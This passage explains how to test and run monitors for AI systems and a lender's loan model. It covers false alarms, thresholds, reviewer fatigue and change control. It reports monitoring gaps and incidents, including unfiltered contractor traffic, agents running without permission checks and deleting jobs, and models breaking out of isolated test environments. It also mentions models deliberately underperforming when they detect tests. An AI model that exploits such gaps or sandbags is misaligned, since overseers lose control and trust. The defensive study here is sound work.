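Testing starts with cases whose answers the testers know, such as the made-up pay slips staff use to test the agent's monitor. The most useful cases come in pairs that differ only in what the monitor should notice. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an agent's misconduct, pairs honest and dishonest versions of the same task, so a monitor can't score well by reacting to the topic. Phrases such as "presented as" gave away the dishonest versions, so the researchers replaced those phrases with neutral wording.

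*Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) creates harmful test cases by altering harmless ones, for example by renaming part of a program "genocide". The tester knows what the monitor should flag, but a simple word filter would also catch a change like this. A test set therefore also needs harmful cases in ordinary language and harmless cases that sound alarming. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes cases where people mean no harm but could be harmed, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug.

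The number of test cases limits how low a false-positive rate the test can support. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would raise no alarms on 59 harmless cases only 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% of the time, so 59 harmless cases without an alarm are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5%. Equally strong evidence that it is below 1% takes 299. The cases have to be independent, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* warns that repeated attempts at the same task don't count as separate cases.

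Engineers then insert faults into a copy of the live system. The lender already sends its monitor a made-up 14-point gap every week, but a fuller test uses gaps of different sizes. With 4,000 applicants per group, chance moves the measured gap by about 1.1 points. A monitor with a 10-point limit should therefore raise an alarm in about 97% of months when the true gap is 12 points, half of months when it is 10, and 3% when it is 8. If the alarm rates in the test are very different, the monitor is itself faulty. Engineers should also corrupt the data feed, for example by recording missing credit histories as short ones.

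The next step is to replay past incidents. The lender has stored the records from the month when its import program cut short the credit histories of 131 declined applicants. It can run these records through a new monitor to find out whether and when an alarm would have gone off. The monitor must receive only what the lender knew at the time, without later corrections. An incident that engineers used to design the monitor doesn't count as a test. Replays also cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so they reveal little about whether the monitor would catch the kinds that people miss.

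After that, the monitor runs silently beside the live system for a few weeks. It processes real cases and records the alarms it would have raised, without blocking anything or interrupting anyone. Staff review these alarms to estimate precision and how many would arrive on a busy day, and they should act on any serious harm they find. If the monitor is an enforcer, the log also lists the decisions it would have changed, so staff can read them before it affects any applicant. A silent run can't show how attackers will respond to being blocked, or how carefully reviewers will work after six months of alarms.

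People also have to check a random sample of the cases the monitor did not flag, both during the silent run and for as long as the monitor is in use.

Engineers repeat the tests whenever the monitored model, the monitor's own model or its instructions change. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitors at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. Each monitor is a language model that checks the products' answers for one kind of failure. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy monitor, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not got worse.

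Running a full test after every small change is expensive, but a short test can show when a full one is needed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from exam design to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. About ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the benchmarks, and the method could also detect that a provider had changed the model behind its service.

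### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and its monitor has 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the figures Zhang and colleagues reported for Claude's self-assessment. The table shows one day's results at two rates of harm, assuming each alarm takes a reviewer five minutes.

| | 0.1% harmful | 0.01% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 100 |
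| True alarms | 780 | 78 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Reviewer time per harmful conversation found | 69 minutes | 10.8 hours |

In general, if *b* is the share of cases that are harmful (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When harm is rare, the false-positive rate affects precision much more than recall does. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising recall from 78% to 100% would increase precision from 7.2% to only 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 13.5%.

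Many test sets hide this problem because half their cases are harmful. On such a set, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.7%. *PreAct-Bench* scores monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall. A monitor that flags everything would get 0.667. One very small language model scored exactly that in all five subject areas, higher than three models built for safety screening, which averaged between 0.18 and 0.26. The small model probably flagged everything, which would mean a million alarms a day in the service above.

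AUROC, the ranking score from the patch experiments, can mislead in the same way. It averages over every possible alarm level, including many that no operator could use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at an alarm level meant to limit false alarms to 5%. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared a simple filter with two language-model monitors on 4,200 decisions, of which 12% were violations. The filter had a lower AUROC, 0.90 against 0.96, but 98% of its alarms were correct, compared with 72% and 74% for the language models. It also caught slightly more violations.

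### Counting alarms by account

At five minutes each, 10,770 alarms would take about 900 hours of work a day. An operator can reduce this by reviewing accounts instead of conversations. Suppose each account has 20 conversations a day, which makes 50,000 accounts, and the 1,000 harmful conversations come from 200 accounts with five each. The software passes an account to a reviewer if it has at least three flags. If false alarms are independent, the probability that 20 harmless conversations produce three or more is

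1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001.

About 50 harmless accounts then reach three flags, along with about 187 of the 200 harmful ones. Reviewers receive 237 accounts instead of 10,770 conversations, and precision rises from 7% to 79%.

The gain depends on harmful conversations repeatedly coming from the same accounts. If each of the 1,000 harmful conversations came from a different account, only about 12 of those accounts would reach three flags. An operator therefore needs a separate rule for conversations so dangerous that a single one warrants action.

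The calculation also assumes that false alarms are random, but they often recur for the same users. A security tester writes attack code every day, a nurse asks about overdoses, and a crime novelist asks how to hide a body. Suppose 500 of the accounts belong to such people and the monitor flags 20% of their conversations, while its overall false-positive rate is still 1%. Each of these accounts then has a 79% chance of reaching three flags in a day, so about 400 of them do so daily, and precision falls to 31%.

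*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a monitor that raised two false alarms on 75 harmless cases, both among the 14 that involved a workplace chat program. Two alarms are too few to establish a rate, but an operator should check for such clusters during the silent run. The operator can compare each account with others in the same line of work, or record an exemption for an account that a reviewer has checked and found legitimate. The exemption should expire, because a thief who steals the account would inherit it.

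A monitor that checks every step of an agent's task has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in a ten-step task and 64% in a twenty-step task. Testers should therefore measure the false-positive rate per step, per task or per account, depending on which of these reviewers will handle.

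### Setting the threshold from costs

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that sets off an alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a case with a given score is harmful. Let *m* be the cost of missing a harmful case, *a* the cost that a false alarm imposes on a harmless person, and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time. Flagging the case always costs *c*, and costs *a* as well if the case is harmless. Leaving it alone costs *m* if it is harmful. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *pm* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*a*, which means

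*p* > (*c* + *a*) / (*m* + *a*).

Suppose an undetected misreading of a pay slip costs €300, a review costs €4, and the delay costs an honest applicant €6. The lender should then review any pay slip with a greater than 10/306 (3.3%) chance of having been misread, so most reviews near that threshold will find nothing. The 3.3% applies to the least suspicious pay slip the lender reviews. If the lender lowered the threshold until only 3.3% of *all* its alarms were correct, many of the extra reviews would cost more than they saved.

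The costs are usually guesses, so it is worth trying several values. As the cost of a missed error rises from €150 to €600, the threshold falls from 6.4% to 1.7%. Leaving out a cost also changes the threshold. A lender that ignores the applicant's €6 cost gets a threshold of 1.3% and will delay many honest people for little benefit.

The best arrangement of monitors also depends on the base rate of errors. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the example of a service that drafts replies to customers, with assumed costs of $50 for each missed error and $0.42 for each false alarm. When 2% of drafts were wrong, the cheapest choice was a single monitor that read the model's internal features, with a high threshold. When 20% were wrong, it was cheaper to flag a draft if either that monitor or a hand-written checker detected an error.

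A false alarm can also damage the work it interrupts. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) considers monitors that interrupt a model partway through a problem to tell it that its last step may be wrong. False warnings spoiled Llama-3.1-8B's sound reasoning so often that 56% to 59% of warnings had to be correct before they helped overall. With another model, more than 70% of warnings could be wrong and they would still help overall.

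Operators often reduce false alarms by requiring a second check, but this usually lowers recall. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that the classifier's first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of real actions, while the full two-stage version wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But the full version missed 17% of harmful actions, up from 6.6% with the first stage alone.

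MagicSchool runs many of its monitors several times on each answer and raises an alarm only if every run fails the answer. If the runs were independent, using three would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to one in a million and recall from 78% to 47%. Both effects are smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Rohlfs and colleagues also chose a model for each monitor and told most of the monitors to fail an answer only for clear or pervasive faults. Before these changes, the monitors raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 test cases, and 24 of the flags were correct. Afterwards, they raised 88 flags, and 43 were correct.

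A threshold chosen on one set of cases may not work as well on another. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, alarm levels meant to keep the false alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 19% to 20% on new cases. After setting its threshold, the lender should check it on different cases, and again during the silent run.

### What alarms do to reviewers

The cost calculation assumes that a reviewer who receives a harmful case will recognise it. Evidence from medicine suggests that this becomes less likely as alerts multiply. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that clinicians at two academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

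Clinicians can be right to override an alert. One medical centre found that 92% of its alerts were clinically insignificant, and its redesigned system sent 75% fewer. But clinicians risk dismissing the important alerts along with the rest.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

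Clinicians also did not respond less to newly introduced reminders as the months passed, though this part of the study covered only six reminders. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, however, the response rate for alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York study was observational, so clinicians with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, it gives an operator a good reason not to send a second alarm about the same account unless something has changed.

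People who supervise AI agents seem to have a similar problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but that figure alone proves little because most requests are harmless. The website Hyrax reports stronger evidence from a test of the same product. Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

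Anthropic had an interest in these results because it used them to justify making the classifier the default. Hyrax also notes that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so people evidently exercise judgement when a request is worth reading. This is a reason to ask them less often, and about larger decisions.

Lowering the alarm threshold can reduce the amount of harm that reviewers catch, because the extra alarms tire them. Suppose a monitor sends 100 alarms a day, 40 of them real, and reviewers recognise 90% of the real ones, or 36. A more sensitive setting sends 400 alarms, 60 of them real. If the extra work cuts the share they recognise to 50%, reviewers find 30. An operator can measure this share by mixing known harmful cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

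### When test results are too good

Recall and precision are only as reliable as the labels that define a harmful case, and human labels are often uncertain. The people who judged cases for *PreAct-Bench* agreed with each other at an average of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed more, at 0.62, with GPT-5-mini, the model that had generated the cases. The researchers took this as confirming the model's labels. But they had also removed annotators who scored very badly, and if they measured those scores against the model's labels, the removal would have raised the agreement with the model.

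Even a small error rate in the labels matters when harm is rare. Suppose a reference model finds all 1,000 harmful conversations in a million but also labels 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful, for a total of 5,995. A perfect monitor, which flags only the real 1,000, would appear to have a recall of 17%, while one that made the same mistakes as the reference model would appear perfect. When two models disagree, people have to find out which is right. At MagicSchool, a second model failed to confirm 94% of 140,000 flags, which showed that something was wrong but not how many of the flags were false.

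Prepared cases can also be easier than real ones. gu-log reports that Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two sets also involve different kinds of harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to one set being artificial. MagicSchool's monitors caught all 570 of its severe test cases, but staff had kept only unambiguous ones. Rohlfs and colleagues also point out that they tuned the monitors on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the fall in false alarms.

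Adding more benchmarks may not help much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models on their eight benchmarks, so good scores on all eight provide much less evidence than eight independent results would. They also warn that a model may deliberately perform worse when it detects a test. Khullar and colleagues found a self-attribution bias, so the test cases for a monitor that judges its own model's work have to include that model's own actions.

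Reviewing only flagged cases lets an operator estimate the monitor's precision but not its recall. In the million conversations above, 220 harmful ones go unflagged, about one in 4,500. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has an 80% chance of containing none of them. Sampling heavily just below the threshold is more efficient. Suppose 150 of the misses are among the 20,000 conversations with the next-highest scores. Checking 2,000 of those at random would find about 15, and multiplying by ten gives the correct estimate of 150.

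The rest are much harder to estimate. If reviewers check another 2,000 conversations from the remaining 969,000 and find no misses, the 969,000 could still contain as many as 1,450. The operator's evidence would then be consistent with a recall as high as 84% or as low as 33%. Complaints, outside reports and a second monitor of a different kind can help find misses that the scores don't reveal.

Such misses are likely when the monitor was trained on the same records as the loan model, and test cases drawn from those records won't reveal them. Suppose the records wrongly list some borrowers as defaulters because a bank in group B's region reported their payments late. The test will then count the monitor as correct when it approves the loan model's decisions to decline similar applicants. The lender can find the error only by checking the records against another source, such as the borrowers'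 own bank statements.

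## Running the monitor through development and use

A monitor that passes its tests in March may no longer suit the lender's system by June, because the lender will have released a dozen new versions of its software and perhaps retrained its model. The lender therefore has to revisit the requirement, the design and the tests at fixed points in its development cycle, and at each point somebody needs the authority to stop a release.

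### Who can stop a release

The last column lists evidence that should stop a release, or reverse one that has already happened.

| Stage | Owner | Document | Evidence that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement review | Head of credit risk | Requirement with its measure, limit, time window and response | Nobody can say which records would reveal a breach |
| Design review | Lead engineer | Map of every route a decision can take, and the monitors on each | A route with no monitor and no approved exemption |
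| Release decision | Chief lending officer; an independent validator can veto | Signed release note with test results and known limits | The monitor misses a made-up 14-point gap |
| Staged rollout | Head of operations | Daily counts of decisions, errors and alarms | The monitor has counted fewer decisions than the model has made |
| Operation | Head of credit risk | Monthly monitoring report | A confirmed breach, or a monitor that has stopped working |
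| Incident review | A manager from outside the team that built the system | Timeline, cause and new requirement | The next version still contains the fault |
| Retirement | Head of operations | Record of what replaces each monitor, and which logs to keep | Applications still reach the old model |

The design review is a good time to ask awkward questions, because the system is still easy to change. Galinkin, who takes the practice from information security, suggests asking how staff would check for drift, whether they could use the logs to find a failure that someone reports, and what the software does automatically with a prediction. If the team forgets to log each applicant's group, it may be unable to add that information to two years of past decisions.

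The validator's veto follows a principle that US bank regulators call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, says people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to change the outcome. At the lender, the validator shouldn't report to the chief lending officer, who probably has targets for the number of loans. The guidance also lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The lender should give each exception an end date, or it may last for years.

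Staged rollout can reveal failures that appear only in a particular workplace. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes monitoring tasks for each phase of development and cites a sepsis warning program that many hospitals used. The program missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of admissions. A hospital could have discovered this before any doctor relied on the program by running it silently for a few months and comparing its alerts with later diagnoses.

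### Releasing every week

A team that releases weekly can't hold seven meetings for each release, and most changes don't need them. The lender could use this routine:

1. The developer states whether a change affects the model, its data, a limit, a monitor or the route that decisions take. If it affects none of these, the ordinary automated tests are enough.
2. Overnight, software runs last month's applications through the new version and feeds the monitor a made-up gap.
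3. The chief lending officer's deputy reads a one-page result and either signs it or sends it to the validator.
4. The new version handles 10% of applications for two days, then all of them. The old version stays ready in case staff need to switch back.

The overnight replay matters because a week of live decisions is too little data to judge fairness. About 920 people from each group apply in a week, so the measured gap between groups has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. In a replay, both versions process applications from the same 4,000 people per group, so only the decisions that differ between versions add uncertainty. If the new version changes 2% of decisions in each group, the lender can measure its effect on the gap to within about 0.6 points.

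Small changes can still add up. Ten weekly releases that each widen the gap by half a point would look harmless individually, but together they would widen it by 5 points. The replay should therefore compare the new version with the launch version as well as with last week's.

A replay can't show how the mix of applicants will change, and the two-day trial adds little information about this. The trial covers about 27 people per group, which is enough to detect a new version that declines everybody, but not a problem much subtler than that.

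### An assurance case for one claim

Suppose the lender wants to tell its board that it will find any approval gap above 5 percentage points within 40 days. Its limit is 10 points, so this would give it an early warning. An assurance case sets out the reasons to believe such a claim. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, describes three steps that a team repeats: set the goal and the properties it requires, act to secure those properties, and collect evidence of the action.

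Every Monday, the lender's monitor computes the gap over the last 30 days and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds 5 points. After a sudden change, the alarm can take up to 37 days, because the window takes 30 days to fill with new decisions and the next Monday may be seven days later. That leaves three days for the head of credit risk to confirm the gap. The claim then depends on three other claims.

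| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision reaches the monitor with the right group | Daily comparison with the number of letters sent; a sample of applicants who stated their group | Decisions that produce no letter |
| A gap above 5 points sets off the alarm | Tests with made-up gaps of different sizes | Chance variation in the measured gap |
| Someone confirms the gap within three days | Response times for surprise test alarms | Holidays and staff changes |

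The second supporting claim is false. Chance moves the 30-day figure by about 1.1 points, so a true gap of just over 5 points would set off the alarm only about half the time on the first Monday with a full window. Lowering the alarm level to 3.2 points would catch 95% of such gaps, but the gap was already 3.5 points at launch, so the alarm would go off on most Mondays. To tell a 3.5-point gap from a 5-point gap, with a 5% chance of error each way, the lender would need about 23,000 decisions per group in each window, nearly six times as many as it has.

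With the alarm level at 5 points, a true gap of 7 points would set off the alarm 97% of the time. Allowing for an occasional late response, the lender could therefore claim about a 95% chance of finding a gap of 7 points or more within 40 days. It would have to accept a false alarm on about one Monday in twelve while the gap stays at its launch level.

The weakest assumption in the revised case is that every decision reaches the monitor. Suppose a furniture chain offers the lender's loans at its checkout and shows customers the decision on a screen. The checkout software sends no letters and doesn't report to the monitor. The number of letters would still match the number of decisions the monitor counted, and the monitor would still pass every test with made-up data. The gap at the checkout could be 20 points without anyone at the lender knowing.

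### 133 million exchanges without a filter

Anthropic's safeguards had a gap of this kind for eleven months. The company disclosed it in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose.

Anthropic runs classifiers that block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with them in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without the classifiers, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often loosely, and Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

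The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. Traffic with this flag skipped the blocking, which might have been reasonable for a few trusted researchers. But the flag also turned off the logging that fed Anthropic's review systems, so the people responsible for the safeguards received no alarms or records from the platforms, and only the raw transcripts remained.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period for misuse of the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors posed as attackers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the contractor transcripts chosen at random. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations contained information that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised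 the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring, but a clean sample of 30 can't rule out as many as 34 cases of misuse among the 378. The check also covered only what people wrote, not the model's answers, so it could have missed a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question. The number of flags doesn't show how many harmful transcripts the check missed. Anthropic could estimate that from the exercises by counting how many of the simulated attacks Sonnet 5 flagged, since it presumably knows which contractors it asked to pose as attackers.

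Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms. It now rates the February risk as low. It says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Two other incidents support that suspicion. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters that block answers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the other incident, in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored asked an agent to start more agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions let the new agents run without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed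 only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

### An inventory of unmonitored paths

The Federal Reserve's guidance describes the common practice of keeping an inventory of models. An inventory would not have revealed Anthropic's gap, because the models had filters and the problem was the route contractors used to reach them. The lender also needs a list of every route to its models.

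| Route | Decisions a month | Gap monitor | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 6,500 | Yes | None |
| Branches | 1,500 | Yes | None |
| Furniture chain's checkout | 900 | No | None; connect it within a week or close it |
| Engineers' test account | 200 | No | Made-up applicants only; expires 31 March |

Staff who write this list from memory will leave out the routes they have forgotten, which are the ones most likely to lack a monitor. The lender can find those routes by having the server that runs the model count every request, regardless of its flags. If the server has answered 9,100 requests and the monitor has received 8,000, the difference is 1,100. Exemptions cover only 200 of these, so 900 decisions are missing from the monitor. The same subtraction at Anthropic would have shown a difference of about 400,000 exchanges a day.

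The engineers' weekly test with made-up data should also cover every route, including the exempt ones, to confirm that the list is right. A setting that turns off blocking should never also turn off logging, because one mistake would then remove both the safeguard and the evidence that it is missing.

### Changes that require a new test

Change control is the procedure by which a team decides who must approve a change and what to test again.

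| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retrained model, or a vendor's upgrade | Replay of past applications; every monitor that uses the model's scores or activations |
| New data source or import program | A sample of inputs against the original source; the monitor's own copy of the same fields |
| Alarm level | Made-up gaps of several sizes; the expected number of false alarms |
| Monitor's code, model or instructions | The full set of monitor tests, with the old and new monitors running side by side for a month |
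| New region, product or route | The requirement itself, its assumptions and the inventory |

The last row is easy to overlook because the code may not change. The lender's original trouble began when it opened in a new region with the same model. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats such an extension as an extra risk, and recommends considering further analysis and reviewing the existing controls. Even a web page can need a fairness check if it discourages people with short credit histories from applying.

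Monitors can also end up outside change control because nobody thinks of them as models. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic from its definition of a model, so a program that subtracts one approval rate from another would probably not count. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore the pay-slip agent, but says that a bank's general risk management should still guide how it controls such tools. The lender should put both the program and the agent on its list anyway. The validator should approve any change to an alarm level before it takes effect, and should be especially suspicious of one proposed in the same week as an alarm.

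A monitor's findings should lead to new requirements. When the lender discovered that its import program had cut short 131 applicants' credit histories, correcting the program fixed only that fault. The incident review should add a requirement that would catch the next such fault, such as "Each night, software compares 50 random credit histories with the credit bureau's files, and holds decline letters if more than one differs." The head of operations is responsible for this requirement, and the faulty records become a permanent test case for later versions.

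Anthropic made similar changes after Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three such incidents to a misconfigured environment that an outside company ran. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These commitments matter because a company's change control doesn't cover its partners' systems.

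### What organisations do in practice

Many teams did little of this in 2021. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute between February and April that year. They found that teams typically assessed risk once during development and then forgot about it. Teams left ethical requirements out or wrote them as broad aims that nobody could check. One interviewee said of a system's distant future, "whether the stuff works in 10 years, it's not under our control". Many of the others wanted continuous monitoring after release but had little guidance on how to do it. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and fairness in 10. Most interviewees worked on research projects, so companies with products in daily use may have been further ahead.

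More methods have been published since then, but they have developed unevenly. In 2025, Naveed and colleagues reviewed 100 academic papers and 36 other sources, such as company blogs and white papers, on monitoring machine-learning systems. They found that methods for tracking accuracy and drift were much more mature than methods for monitoring responsible use, including fairness, and that the sources often left out the difficulties practitioners face.

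The newest broad evidence is the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, which draws on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The participants were still unsure who should monitor a system, how often, and how much of the work people should check. They had chosen to attend a workshop on monitoring, so organisations in general have probably settled fewer of these questions. None of the three studies measures how many organisations monitor their deployed systems or how many failures they catch.

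Anthropic gives an unusually specific description of its internal monitoring, which thezvi quotes. One Claude model checks the outputs of most employees' agents, including all traffic from the most common agent software. Another checks both prompts and outputs, but only for a quarter of the cases in which a common coding agent might take an action with real consequences, and for 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true alarms. People review about 50 records of agents' work a week.

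Even with this much monitoring, Anthropic had to search old records after the security tests went wrong. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar asked whether the three incidents Anthropic had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four tests in which models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four tests. An inventory of test environments, with a weekly check that each was offline, would have taken far less work than the search.

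### What monitoring costs

The lender's gap monitor only has to count decisions, so its computing costs are small. Computing costs matter more for language models, unless they assess themselves in the way Zhang and colleagues describe, so an operator may check only a sample of the traffic. Sampling saves money but can miss rare harms. If a harm occurs 100 times on a route where the monitor checks 0.2% of traffic, there is an 82% chance that the monitor checks none of the 100 cases.

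Staff time is the larger cost. Suppose that each month the lender's staff compare 50 declines with credit bureau files at ten minutes each, check 300 pay-slip readings at three minutes each, and spend an hour on each of four releases. That comes to about 27 hours a month. Reopening the 131 faulty applications, at two hours each, would take 262 hours, or nearly ten months' worth of checks. The comparison leaves out the work of building the monitor, but also the harm to the applicants.

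Delaying a repair can hurt the people the monitor is supposed to protect. If a repair would narrow the gap from 14 points to 5, each week of testing means about 80 fewer approvals in group B. For urgent repairs, the lender should have a faster procedure in which the validator runs the overnight replay, approves the release the next morning, and completes the other tests within two weeks. If staff start using this procedure for ordinary features, the normal one is probably too slow.

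### The case for outside audit

Internal monitoring can miss the same problems as the people who set it up, as happened on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank's internal auditors judge whether its model checks are rigorous, but don't repeat those checks. Because these auditors work for the bank, there is a case for bringing in someone from outside.

How much an outsider can find depends on the terms of the review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends, among other things, that Anthropic survey more employees about how they use its models and give them more detailed answers to choose from. This kind of review improves the evidence behind a company's claims.

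The terms for the August report were narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. A reviewer who receives only a report can find weak arguments but is unlikely to find a route that the company forgot to mention.

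Anthropic also used one of its own models to review the draft. The Next Web reports that the review took an instance of Mythos 5 24 minutes, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review described the draft as largely faithful, but criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. This was a useful check, but the company chose the reviewer, trained it and decided what to do about its findings. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the whole report, had not asked for one.

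People usually object to giving outsiders more access because of cost, delay, and the risk to private data and security, but an auditor can do a good deal without reading any customer's file. At the lender, the auditor could compare the server's count of requests with each monitor's count, choose which routes to test, and submit made-up applications on unannounced days. A METR staff member did something similar for Anthropic by looking for ways around its internal monitoring. According to thezvi, the tester found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.
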